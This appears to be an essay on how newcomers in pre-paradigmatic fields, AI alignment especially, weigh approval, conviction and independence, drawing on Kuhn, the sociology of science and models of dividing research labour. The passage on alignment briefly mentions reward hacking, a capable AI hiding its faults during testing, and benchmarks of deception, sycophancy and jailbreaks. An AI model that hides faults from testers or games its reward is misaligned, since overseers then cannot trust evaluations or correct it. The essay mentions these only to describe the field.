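# Permission, conviction and independence in pre-paradigmatic research communities

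## What permission, conviction and independence mean in a field without agreed methods

In a pre-paradigmatic field, researchers do not yet share a set of problems, methods and standards for good work. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962), describes the study of light before Newton this way, and researchers now often apply the label to AI alignment, the effort to make capable AI systems behave acceptably. A newcomer with an unusual idea has no agreed standard for judging whether it deserves years of work. They have to decide whose opinion to seek, and what to do if that opinion is discouraging or never comes.

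Chris Olah dropped out of university to help an acquaintance fight criminal charges (the court found the man innocent). In 2012 he took a Thiel Fellowship, which gave people under twenty $100,000 to work on their own projects. Over the following years he settled on studying what happens inside neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of being written by hand. He believed that people could understand these programs with enough effort, and he called this "a big bet" that most others were not making. He told the story in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. By then, still without a degree, he had worked at Google Brain, led a team at OpenAI and left to help start a new AI company.

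Someone hoping to follow Olah would have met contradictory advice. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Leike, then a research scientist at DeepMind, recommended the ordinary route of a degree in computer science and mathematics, a published paper, and then a PhD under a supervisor with plenty of time. Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler told 80,000 Hours that people should "just dive in" and find out what they need to know as they go. Ziegler had left a PhD, and he prepared for his OpenAI interview from a list of 50 key papers. Olah tells almost everyone who writes to him to go to university, because he thinks most people struggle to work hard without an outside push. His test is whether the person has already carried out a large project that nobody made them do. That seems sensible, but Olah passed the test himself, and interviewers rarely seek out people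 for whom the unusual route failed.

Besides money, the fellowship gave Olah permission, meaning whatever makes a person feel entitled to attempt a problem. Permission can come from a credential, a grant, an invitation, somebody else's example or the person's own decision. Olah found it "much easier to do unusual things when you're validated by a third party". The adults around him had been unsupportive until then, and he thought their change of mind was worth more than the funding. The fellowship was also external validation, which is any sign of approval from others, including jobs, citations, upvotes and a mentor's praise.

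Conviction is the willingness to keep working on an idea while most informed people doubt or ignore it. Olah compares research to a market. A researcher can work on what everybody agrees is important and make it happen a week or a month sooner, which Olah considers valuable, or look for problems that the rest of the field undervalues. Only the second strategy requires conviction. A researcher can have conviction without believing an idea will probably work, and may spend three years on one with a one-in-ten chance if success would matter enough and nobody else is trying. Many of the things Olah tried early on did not work very well. Feeling sure of an idea is not enough for conviction, because a researcher may still drop it when two colleagues show little interest.

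Independence means choosing problems and judging results for oneself. It is compatible with having an employer, since Olah pursued his bet while working at large laboratories. A grantee can lose it by choosing projects to please the next funder. Researchers can also lose it through deference, which means adopting a belief or research direction because someone they trust holds it. The alternative to deference is an inside view, a person's own model of a question, built from reasons they can state and defend.

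A beginner can ask for advice without deferring to it. Olah suggests that beginners list problems and have a mentor rate each from one to ten, since otherwise they must finish a whole project to learn whether it was worth starting. If the two disagree, they can talk it through, or the beginner can run the experiment. The beginner is deferring when they drop the low-scoring problems and cannot say what was wrong with them.

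### Research before a first paradigm

Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean, roughly, an achievement that a scientific community accepts as a model for further work. Newton's *Opticks* was one. Before it, there was no generally accepted view of light. One school thought light was particles coming off objects, another thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third explained it as an interaction between that medium and something the eye sent out. Each school gave most weight to the observations it could explain best, and gave ad hoc explanations for the others or left them for later. Writers on optics had no common body of belief to rely on, so each "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations" and wrote as much to answer the rival schools as to explain nature.

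This sort of disagreement extends to what counts as a finding. Early writers on electricity knew that a rubbed glass rod attracts chaff, but almost none of their compilations mention that the chaff then bounces off. They thought the bounce was mechanical, though later physicists recognised it as electrical repulsion. If a newcomer had proposed to spend two years studying it, well-informed people would probably have said that it had nothing to do with electricity.

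Electricity's path to a paradigm offers some evidence both for and against stubbornness. One school held that electricity was a fluid. This theory explained the known facts of attraction and repulsion poorly, but several people who believed it thought of bottling the fluid, which led in the early 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to win over the next generation, even though his theory never fully accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent, stuck to his own views and, as Franklin put it, lived to see himself "the last of his Sect". Before anyone had explained the jar, conviction would have looked much the same on both sides.

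Once a field has a paradigm, most of its members do what Kuhn called normal science. They extend the accepted achievement to new cases, measure its constants more precisely and clear up its ambiguities. He called their problems puzzles, because a puzzle has a solution that a skilled person can expect to reach. Researchers draw new puzzles and ways of attacking them from the accepted achievement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, and they judge proposed solutions against it.

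In a field with a paradigm, a supervisor can tell a student with some authority that a problem is a good one, and later whether the student has solved it. Kuhn remarks that if the student fails, the failure usually reflects on the student and not on nature. That is harsh, but the student learns something definite. Before a first paradigm, a failed project could mean that the student was clumsy, the idea was wrong, or the whole school of thought was mistaken.

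Kuhn warned in his preface that this before-and-after division was "much too schematic", since something much like a paradigm guides each of the early schools too. So a newcomer will usually find standards, and people who apply them confidently, but those standards belong to one school, and a rival school would judge the same work differently.

### What approval supplies

If experts lack a shared test of merit, their approval is a poor guide to whether a newcomer's idea is good. But the lack of a test also makes it harder for newcomers to catch their own mistakes. A bad idea can seem promising for years because failed predictions don't reliably expose it. A newcomer who ignores everybody therefore loses one of the few available checks for error.

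In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. When scoring alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, which is about chance. After discussion, agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49 percent across all judgments, so discussion alone did not improve it. For judgments held with strong confidence, it was 68 percent.

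Baig and colleagues also studied transcripts of the discussions to see why people disagreed. In 17 percent of disagreements, one judge had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one did not know of relevant earlier work. Larger shares came from different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave (23 percent), and from different ways of weighing importance, tractability and novelty (21 percent). A shared paradigm would resolve much of the disagreement from these last two causes.

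The figures probably make expert judgment look worse than it is. An AI model wrote the proposals, and the team filtered them for quality before the researchers saw them, so the real differences between them may have been small. The judges had between six months and four years of experience and sometimes scored work outside their own specialities. When a confident judge scored two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, agreement rose to 83 percent, though on fewer than twenty comparisons. Experts may well be able to tell a strong idea from a weak one even if they cannot rank two decent ones.

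Mature fields also have low agreement. The sociologist Stephen Cole argued in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations* that reviewers agree little at the research frontier of every science, and that the social sciences are not significantly worse. But in 2016, McFarland and co-authors at Stanford measured consensus and the pace of discovery from the text of published articles, and found consistent differences between the "hard" sciences and the social sciences. Both can be true if mature fields have settled more questions but are no better at judging new proposals. The *TASTE* exercise had no comparison group, such as chemists, so it cannot show that safety researchers agree less than other people do. The main advantage of a mature field may be that its members find out sooner who was right.

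Approval can give a researcher information, resources and reassurance, and people easily confuse the three. The information is about the quality of an idea. The resources include money, time, equipment and colleagues. Reassurance makes it easier for researchers to keep going and to explain themselves to their families. Olah's fellowship brought resources and, by his account, even more reassurance. It can't have carried much information about whether people could understand neural networks, because he had yet to do most of the work. A mentor's rating from one to ten brings no resources and is nearly all information, which is as good as the mentor's judgment.

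A funder with money for five projects turns down the sixth even if it is good. The applicant loses resources and may learn nothing about the idea's merit, but will very likely take the rejection as a judgment of it. An applicant who needs the money also has a reason to prefer legible work, whose value an outsider can judge quickly, such as a benchmark result or a theorem. So a person who wanted only the resources can end up working on a different problem. Some sociologists go further and treat recognition as a form of social control.

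### Whether AI alignment is pre-paradigmatic

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines AI alignment as the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable AI systems acceptably compatible with human values, even under attack or in conditions unlike those of training. Alignment is one part of AI safety, which also includes company procedures and regulation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people as a threat to human existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Olah co-wrote, then turned this concern into a research agenda, a connected set of problems with a stated reason why solving them would help. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way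 to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Later strands include interpretability, Olah's subject, and AI control, the search for ways to constrain systems that might do harm.

Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short page by a group that works on the theory of agents, gives the usual reason for calling the field pre-paradigmatic, which is that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Agreement is hard partly because the systems people worry about most do not exist yet. Researchers disagree about how much experiments on today's models reveal about far more capable ones, and they cannot settle this by running more of them. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) observe in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that many tasks in managing AI risk lack practical empirical feedback and need the sort of argument that philosophers use.

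Navaie points out that safety researchers must also justify the claim that no unacceptable failure will occur, and that a capable system might hide its faults during testing, so passing a test proves less than it seems to. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With one coder and so small a sample, the evidence is thin, and the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check extends to about 28 percent. Mature fields can neglect replication too, so the finding bears more on how well researchers check one another's work than on whether they share a paradigm.

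One objection to the label "pre-paradigmatic" is that "pre" suggests a single paradigm is on its way, and Kuhn gives limited grounds for expecting one. He thought it was an open question which parts of social science had acquired paradigms at all. He also claimed that journals, societies and curricula tend to form around a field's first paradigm, but he excepted medicine, technology and law because they exist to meet an outside need. Alignment also exists to meet an outside need. Kuhn added that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems that do not reduce to puzzles, and he suggested that curing cancer and securing a lasting peace may not be puzzles. If alignment researchers agreed on a set of solvable puzzles, they might make their science more orderly without getting closer to safe AI.

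There are also doubts about whether the label is still accurate. Dovetail itself grants that people in the field broadly agree on a cluster of problems, even if they lack the concepts to handle them. And some of the work now looks like ordinary empirical science. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, notes that public benchmarks already measure many alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The researchers gave AI agents the task of devising training methods to reduce ten such failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities, and the best methods reduced the failures significantly. The agents had a score to work towards, which is close to having a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. Anthropic, the AI company behind the work,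 cautions that evaluations of this kind are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that the researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The label "pre-paradigmatic" seems to fit the choice between research agendas better than the work inside some of them. A newcomer who joins the benchmark work can find out fairly soon whether a method lowers the failure rate. A newcomer who doubts that the benchmark measures anything important, or who has their own agenda, is in much the same position as a writer on optics before Newton. A subject can also become less pre-paradigmatic over time. Olah said in 2021 that he and his collaborators could read entire algorithms off a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and an achievement like that gives other people something to copy and extend.

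### Kinds of evidence

No single method can show when approval helps a researcher and when it distorts the work. Sociologists have studied how scientific communities give recognition and what members do to get it, but their theories are better for proposing mechanisms than for measuring them. Researchers can use mathematical models to test whether a community as a whole does better when some members keep disagreeing with the majority, though the results depend on the modeller's assumptions. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of one factor, such as an expected evaluation or a unanimous group, but they usually involve short tasks that have little in common with a decade of research. Career and grant records cover real scientists over many years and can show whether risky projects are worthwhile, although it is hard to separate the effect of funding from the funder's choice of people.

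Histories of cybernetics and AI show in detail how particular people came to feel entitled to work on their problems, but historians of these fields know how the stories ended, as Kuhn did when he wrote about Franklin and Nollet. First-person accounts by alignment researchers, including John Wentworth's advice to independent researchers, are good evidence of what people believe helped them. Several training programmes set out to produce independent researchers, and an outsider can compare their results with that aim. Surveys can show how common an experience is in the field, but seldom what caused it.

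## How recognition rewards and controls scientists

Journals rarely pay scientists for their papers. In *The Scientific Community* (1965), the sociologist Warren Hagstrom compared publishing to giving a gift. A scientist gives information to colleagues, who give recognition in return by citing the work, inviting its author to speak or remembering whose result it was. Hagstrom noticed that scientists, like other gift-givers, tend to deny wanting anything back, but they still mind when recognition doesn't come. Robert Merton, the leading sociologist of science at the time, had already documented how bitterly scientists fight over who discovered something first.

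*The reward system of science* (2017) explains that Merton saw recognition as a reward for scientists who lived up to norms such as universalism (judging claims without regard to who makes them) and organised scepticism. Hagstrom thought recognition also affected what scientists chose to study. Only colleagues can give it, so a scientist who wants it will lean towards problems those colleagues already want solved and methods they already trust, without being told to. A newcomer who solves an unorthodox problem can expect little recognition, because few colleagues were waiting for the answer.

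Hagstrom also saw competition drive some scientists away from popular problems, where somebody else may publish first, and towards less crowded ones. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, describe the choice in economic terms, with scientists weighing the possible rewards of a major discovery against the value of the projects they would set aside. The wish for recognition can therefore lead scientists to neglected problems if they expect colleagues to recognise a solution, which they often can't expect in a pre-paradigmatic field.

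### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, defended the control that scientists exercise over one another. He asked readers to imagine a team trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few pieces will fit together. If they work in sight of one another, each piece placed shows the others what to try next. A manager directing every move would limit the team to the ability of one person. Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate by what he called mutual adjustment, choosing their own problems and responding to one another's published results.

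This works only if the helpers agree on when a piece fits. Polanyi thought scientists judged contributions by plausibility, scientific value and originality. A claim is plausible if it looks sound given current knowledge. Its value combines accuracy, importance to the wider theory and the interest of the subject. Originality is the degree of surprise a discovery should cause among scientists. Plausibility and value favour conformity, while originality favours dissent, and Polanyi considered this tension essential. He thought a newcomer should accept most of what the field believes and challenge it on a particular point.

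Polanyi gave an example of how strict the plausibility standard can be. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to deliver startling amounts of energy to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none believed the result or thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi judged that they had missed nothing by ignoring it.

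As a young man, Polanyi himself proposed a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces that Einstein and other scientists dismissed. Chemists accepted it only much later. In a 1963 essay on the episode, he still doubted that science could have avoided the mistake. He had argued more generally the year before that scientific opinion will sometimes suppress good unorthodox work for a while, but "these risks have to be taken", because otherwise cranks and dabblers would take over. His position deserves respect because he had been harmed by the practice he defended, though his other research kept him employed in the meantime.

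Polanyi also argued that scientists can share standards, even though each understands only a tiny part of science, because they can judge their neighbours' work and the neighbours can judge the work next to theirs. This forms chains of overlapping competence from astronomy to medicine. In a pre-paradigmatic field these chains are weak, because rival schools apply different standards, as they did in early optics. A newcomer to such a field has much less settled belief to accept before rebelling on a particular point. Polanyi would not have called that freedom, because he thought that where no sound scientific opinion existed, research stagnated and people built reputations on "mere empty boasts".

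### Who gets a hearing

Recognition also affects whose work people notice. In 1968 Merton named the Matthew effect after the line in Matthew's gospel about giving more to those who already have. He drew on interviews with Nobel laureates. One of them, a physicist, said that the world "tends to give the credit to already famous people". When a famous scientist and an unknown one make the same discovery, or write a paper together, readers mostly remember the famous one. This bias favoured the laureates, so they had little reason to exaggerate it, but interviews can't show how large it is.

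Merton thought the effect unfair to individuals but partly useful to science, because nobody can read everything and a known name helps readers choose. Rayleigh wrote in a biography of his father, also a famous physicist, that the British Association rejected one of his father's papers as the work of a crank when it arrived without his name. The officials found merit in it once they learned who had written it. The younger Rayleigh's name got his own hydrogen experiments into print, but it could not make anyone believe them. If an unknown newcomer publishes an unorthodox paper, most likely nobody will read it closely enough to disagree. A well-known co-author would make a close reading more likely, but might get most of the credit.

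The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu took a less friendly view of this exchange. In a 1975 essay on the scientific field, he pointed out that only a scientist's competitors are able to recognise the scientist's work. A newcomer can choose succession, which means making the kind of contribution that established scientists already reward and eventually inheriting their position. Or they can choose subversion and try to change what counts as good work. Succession offers a fairly predictable career, while subversion is much riskier because the newcomer must do without established scientists' approval until the new standards prevail.

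Bourdieu expected the revolutionaries in a mature science to be the newcomers richest in what he called scientific capital, roughly competence plus reputation, rather than the people with least to lose. He reasoned that as a science matures, overturning it takes more training and more command of earlier results. Newcomers need less scientific capital to enter a young field. Subversion is also harder to define there, because a newcomer may reject one school's standards while following another's exactly.

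### Dependence and uncertainty

Colleagues have far more control over a physicist's choices than over a literary critic's. Richard Whitley's *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984) treats each science as an organisation in which people work for reputation, and tries to explain such differences with two variables. Mutual dependence is how much researchers need one another, both for usable results and techniques and for agreement that their problems matter. Task uncertainty is how unpredictable the work is, which depends on whether standard procedures give reliable results and whether researchers agree on what is worth doing.

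*A diachronic study of historiography* (2018) describes how the sociologist Stephan Fuchs later turned these variables into predictions. He expected a field to become more specialised, with researchers dividing up a common task, when dependence is high and uncertainty is low. He expected it to fragment when dependence is low and uncertainty is high, and he placed most of the social sciences and humanities in this second group.

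A pre-paradigmatic field has high task uncertainty almost by definition, but its mutual dependence can vary. If dependence is low, a newcomer can begin nearly anything without asking, but nobody may ever use the result. Dependence is high if a few people control the jobs, money or equipment. Whitley put German psychology before 1933 in this category, because powerful professors ran its rival schools. A newcomer in such a field has to satisfy one patron, whose judgment may be no more reliable than anyone else's. A single large funder could likewise make a field look more united without making its questions less uncertain.

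### Who can afford to deviate

Sociologists have long suspected that people in the middle of a hierarchy conform the most. People at the top feel secure enough to break with convention, and people at the bottom who don't expect to rise have nothing to gain by following it. Those in the middle follow it because they could still rise or fall. In 2001, Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman tested this in two markets (Stanford GSB, 2001). They tracked 516 Silicon Valley law firms over fifty years to see which took up family law, a less prestigious speciality than corporate law. They also studied the 1996 recommendations of securities analysts, who risked losing their sources in a company if they told investors to sell its stock. Under 5 percent of the recommendations were to sell. In both markets, the highest- and lowest-ranked were the most likely to break with convention.

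It isn't clear how well this carries over to science, because a law firm that starts handling divorces is not proposing a new theory of law. There are also limits to what those with high status can get away with. In *Betrayal as Market Barrier*, Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman studied elite corporate law firms in Boston, which often took on family law but avoided personal injury cases because their corporate clients saw representing injured individuals as disloyal. Scientists may likewise tolerate an eminent colleague's odd hobby but not an attack on the work that made them all eminent.

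In *Who moves to the methodological edge*, Koppman and Leahey (2019) ran a closer test by tracing which sociologists published with three methods that were decades old but still uncommon. Two, correspondence analysis and sequence analysis, are fairly close to ordinary statistics. The third, qualitative comparative analysis, looks for combinations of conditions that produce an outcome across a small number of cases, and departs furthest from the field's usual practice. They compared users of each method with randomly chosen sociologists from the subfields it had reached.

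Sociologists in the top fifty departments took up correspondence analysis at about four times the rate of others and sequence analysis at about twice the rate, though the second difference was only marginally significant. They took up the most divergent of the three methods at half the rate of others. Sociologists with longer careers used all three more. One reading is that prestige protects people who experiment a little but also gives them a stake in the existing order. Seniority usually brings a job that is hard to lose, and that security seems to help people take up even the most divergent method.

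When Koppman and Leahey divided departments into high, middle and low, they found no dip in deviance in the middle. They don't regard this as a refutation, because Phillips and Zuckerman expected deviance at the bottom only from permanent outsiders, and a publishing sociologist at an unranked university still hopes to advance. A doctoral student in an unorthodox field and an independent researcher applying for a second grant are in much the same position. They may have little status, but they conform like the middle because they want to rise. Someone with a private income and no wish for an academic job is closer to a true outsider.

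In the study's 25 interviews, the most common successful strategies for managing the risk involved also showing competence in conventional methods. Trying to build a reputation through the unconventional method mostly failed. People who had worked at the same institution as Charles Ragin, who developed the most divergent method, used it at roughly 3.6 times the rate of those who had not. For the other two methods, sharing an institution with the person who had brought the method into sociology made no clear difference.

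### Movements and migrants

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, argue that such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status members of a field are unhappy with its main tendencies. They define a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme that others in the field resist. Its success then depends on securing resources such as jobs and prestige, having places to meet recruits, and presenting its ideas in ways that fit what people in the field already care about. According to *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, they stress status because older, eminent scholars have the freedom and resources to lead. Well-connected younger scholars come close but lack the same protection.

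One of their examples is Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to Talcott Parsons led to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations. Parsons dominated American sociology and had supervised Garfinkel's doctorate at Harvard. Whether this counts as a revolt from above depends on when one measures Garfinkel's status, since he began as a well-connected junior and was a professor by the time the movement had a name. Frickel and Gross also allow that movements arising inside a field more often have younger leaders than those tied to wider social movements. Newcomers can also start a movement by entering a field together. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) cites their example of women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the prevailing wisdom did not match their experience.

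The same essay objects to the phrase "general theory" because Frickel and Gross list helpful conditions but say little about how these work in particular cases. They studied failed movements as well as successful ones, which many historians don't do. But they relied on selected case studies, which are much less likely to include an obscure person's failed revolt.

Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins (1966) suggested another candidate, the migrant. People in several countries had the ideas needed for experimental psychology, but *Social factors in the origins of a new science* argues that it became a discipline in Germany because of the academic job market there. Physiology had more prestige than philosophy, but by the 1870s it had few professorships left for young physiologists, while philosophy had more openings. Wilhelm Wundt, trained in physiology, took a chair of philosophy at Zurich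 in 1874 and moved to Leipzig the next year. He applied physiological methods to philosophical questions, and students came to him to learn a new occupation. Ben-David and Collins called this role-hybridisation. The historian Dorothy Ross disputed their account in the same journal a year later, and a single discipline is limited evidence for a general rule.

Wundt's status is hard to rank on a single scale because he was new to philosophy but brought the standing of physiology with him. He could also judge his work by standards from outside philosophy, so he needed less reassurance from philosophers. A newcomer to a pre-paradigmatic field from physics or mathematics may have the same advantage, but also has the same temptation to pick whatever questions suit their old tools.

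### What would decide between them

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Phillips and Zuckerman counted acts of deviance, which need no followers. Koppman and Leahey counted published uses, which needed an editor's agreement. Frickel and Gross wrote about movements, which exist only once other people have joined. A person who spends ten years on a strange theory and persuades nobody is a deviant by the first count and missing from the other two. Outsiders could easily attempt more unorthodox work even if the attempts that last are those of established people. Frickel is firm that merit alone does not decide which ideas last. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), he says that winning ideas are the ones whose champions organise support for them. His interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time,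 an AI safety organisation with an obvious interest in the answer.

To settle the question, a researcher would need to record unorthodox projects when they begin, note each person's status and job security at that point, and follow every project, including those never published. The comparison should use rates per person, since junior people outnumber eminent ones. If newcomers start such projects as often as professors do but rarely get published or funded, the obstacle is gatekeeping. If they seldom start, they are probably holding themselves back, and easier publication would not help much. Comparing the same people before and after they get a permanent job would also help to separate the effect of security from that of talent.

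Koppman and Leahey made a small attempt to fill this gap by surveying their comparison group, where they found eighteen people who had used one of the methods in unpublished work. They were generally younger than the published users and had fewer articles, but did not differ significantly on the main variables. With so few cases and response rates between 34 and 48 percent, Koppman and Leahey could easily have missed a real difference. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he wanted to compare movements across disciplines and over several decades, but had not yet worked out how to identify them systematically. Failed movements would be the hardest to find because they leave the fewest papers.

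## Mathematical models of when a field needs dissenters

Failed projects leave few papers, but modellers can count every failed project in a simulated scientific community. They can therefore ask whether a field does better when some of its members work on ideas that the others think inferior. However, they have to assume what scientists want and how good their judgment is, and the answers depend heavily on both assumptions.

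The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a group of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They could use X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agreed that X-rays gave an individual chemist the better chance, so everyone used X-rays. They never found the structure, because only model-building would have worked. Each chemist had chosen sensibly, but someone in charge of the whole group would have told some of them to build models.

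Kitcher thought real sciences had benefited from people who chose less sensibly. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alexander du Toit went on developing the theory of continental drift even though geologists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could be large enough to move continents. Kitcher allowed that du Toit may have been irrational, but thought geology was better off for it. He said much the same of Joseph Priestley, who defended the mistaken phlogiston theory of burning after nearly every other chemist had given it up, and so made sure that it got every chance.

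One could object that du Toit didn't need to be irrational, since a scientist can work on a theory without believing it. Kitcher answered that this makes sense only for someone who takes account of what everyone else is doing. A lone inquirer who wants true beliefs has little reason to develop a theory that is probably false, but a member of a community may have a good reason if enough people are already working on the more likely one.

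He then asked when a community should divide its labour. Suppose a method's chance of success rises with the number of people working on it, quickly at first and then more slowly towards a ceiling. Let the ceilings of the two methods be p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the higher, and suppose both methods respond to extra people at the same rate, k. A community of N researchers should then divide whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, and the best number for the stronger method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/(2k). With ten researchers, ceilings of 0.6 and 0.2, and k at 0.5, about six should work on the stronger method and about four on the weaker one, even though its ceiling is only a third as high.

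### Ten researchers and two methods

Kitcher suspected that ambition might produce this division where concern for the truth alone had failed. His second group of chemists cared only about winning a prize, and he assumed that everyone using a successful method was equally likely to win it. A simple case shows when this works. Unlike his, it allows both methods to succeed, which he ruled out to keep the algebra short.

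Ten researchers choose between two methods. Method A succeeds with probability 0.6 if at least six people work on it. Method B succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of A, if at least four people work on it. If all ten choose A, the chance of success is 0.6. If four move to B, the field fails only when both methods fail, with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the chance that at least one method succeeds is 0.68.

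Suppose success brings one unit of credit, which the methods split evenly if both succeed. The people on each method share its credit equally. With six people on A and four on B, A succeeds alone with probability 0.48 and together with B with probability 0.12. Its expected credit is 0.48 + 0.06 = 0.54, or 0.09 per person. B's expected credit is 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14, or 0.035 per person. A person who leaves B for A can expect about 0.086. The three left on B can no longer succeed, so they leave too, even though the original split is best for the field.

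The result is different if one person is enough for B. The table gives each person's expected credit in both cases.

| People on A and B | Chance of success if B needs four | Credit per person on A | Credit per person on B | Chance of success if B needs one | Credit per person on A | Credit per person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.060 | – | 0.60 | 0.060 | – |
| 9 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.060 | 0.140 |
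| 8 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.068 | 0.070 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.077 | 0.047 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.68 | 0.090 | 0.035 | 0.68 | 0.090 | 0.035 |

The first person to switch now expects 0.14, against 0.06 for staying on A. A second gains slightly by following, but a third would lose. The group settles with eight people on A and two on B, even if nobody particularly likes B. The second person on B adds nothing to the chance of success, but A has more people than it needs.

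A theorist who needs only a notebook is roughly in the position of the lone switcher, while someone who needs a laboratory is in the four-person case. Kitcher's remedy for the laboratory was to let its director move everyone at once, but that wouldn't help here because each of the four would still drop from 0.06 to 0.035. Moving together would benefit them if B's chance of success were above about 0.34. If that chance were between about 0.34 and 0.49, however, each of the four would then do better by returning to A, so the project would survive only if the director could keep the group together. Kitcher thought "a certain amount of local autocracy" might be good for science for this sort of reason.

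Overconfidence would also keep the four on B. If they all believed that B had a 60 percent chance, each would expect 0.105 in credit and stay. They would be wrong about the odds and worse off in credit, but the field would have its 0.68. Conviction would also keep them there, without the mistake, if they knew that B was unlikely to succeed and cared enough about the problem to accept less credit.

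### What the prize has to reward

Recognition motivates scientists, as Hagstrom and Merton argued, but the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, even if someone else makes it only a week later. Michael Strevens defended this apparent unfairness in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He treated a reward system as a way to spread researchers across programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. A second discovery of the same thing usually adds little for society, so he thought it efficient to reward people for the chance of being first. The halving rule in the ten-person case gives the same expected credit as a winner-takes-all rule, provided A and B are equally likely to finish first when both succeed.

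Two later papers attack the assumptions behind this defence. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) points out that the defence assumes announced discoveries are sound, although the priority rule itself discourages scientists from checking them. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) argues that the way news of a discovery spreads through a community undermines the picture of priority as a fair reward for benefits produced.

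A more basic difficulty for a pre-paradigmatic field is that Kitcher assumes scientists know each method's chance of success. He defended this as an idealisation of ordinary rough judgments, such as the sense that too many people are using one method. But the researchers in *TASTE* could barely agree on which of two proposals was better. If ten people have ten different opinions about the best method, they will divide their labour without any prize to encourage them. They may even divide it too much, because if each method needs four people and has only one, none can succeed. Such a field could need fewer dissenters and more people willing to join somebody else's project.

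### How a consensus can form from two opinions

Disagreement among individuals doesn't guarantee diversity, because people also watch what others do. Two economics papers from 1992 independently showed that sensible people who watch one another can all make the same mistake. One was by Abhijit Banerjee. The other, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), defined an informational cascade as a situation in which a person does best by following earlier decisions, whatever their own information suggests.

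Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether to take up a new idea, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private opinion that is right 70 percent of the time, and can see what earlier researchers decided but not what they thought. Ann goes first and follows her own opinion. If Bob's opinion matches hers, he makes the same decision. If it doesn't, the two opinions cancel out, and he follows his own. So far, anyone watching can work out both their opinions from their decisions.

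Carol comes third. If Ann and Bob both take up the idea, she knows that they both liked it. Even if she dislikes it, opinions are two to one in favour, so she takes it up too. Since she would do so whatever she thought, Dan learns nothing from her decision. He is therefore in the same position she was in, and he takes up the idea, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob both turn the idea down, everyone after them does too. If they split, Carol decides as though she were first.

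A pair is right together with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and wrong together with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise the two disagree, and the process repeats with the next pair. The chance that the cascade is wrong is therefore 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5 percent. On average, only three or four people use their own opinion before the cascade starts. If 25 people had instead judged the idea independently and voted, the majority would have been wrong only about 2 percent of the time, because the vote would have used all 25 opinions.

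The chance of a wrong cascade depends on what people do when the evidence is balanced. In the original 1992 version, they toss a coin instead of trusting their own judgment, and the chance rises to about 25 percent. Either way, a person who copies does better than one who decides alone and is wrong 30 percent of the time, so it is reasonable for a newcomer to follow a crowd. But it would be a mistake to count 25 people who have taken up an agenda as 25 separate judgments in its favour, because only two of them might have judged it independently.

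One rejection can lead to others in the same way. Bikhchandani and his co-authors gave the example of a referee who learns that two other journals have turned a paper down. The referee should become more doubtful, so a good paper could become unpublishable. An applicant rejected by four funders should want to know whether each judged the proposal independently or three were influenced by the first rejection.

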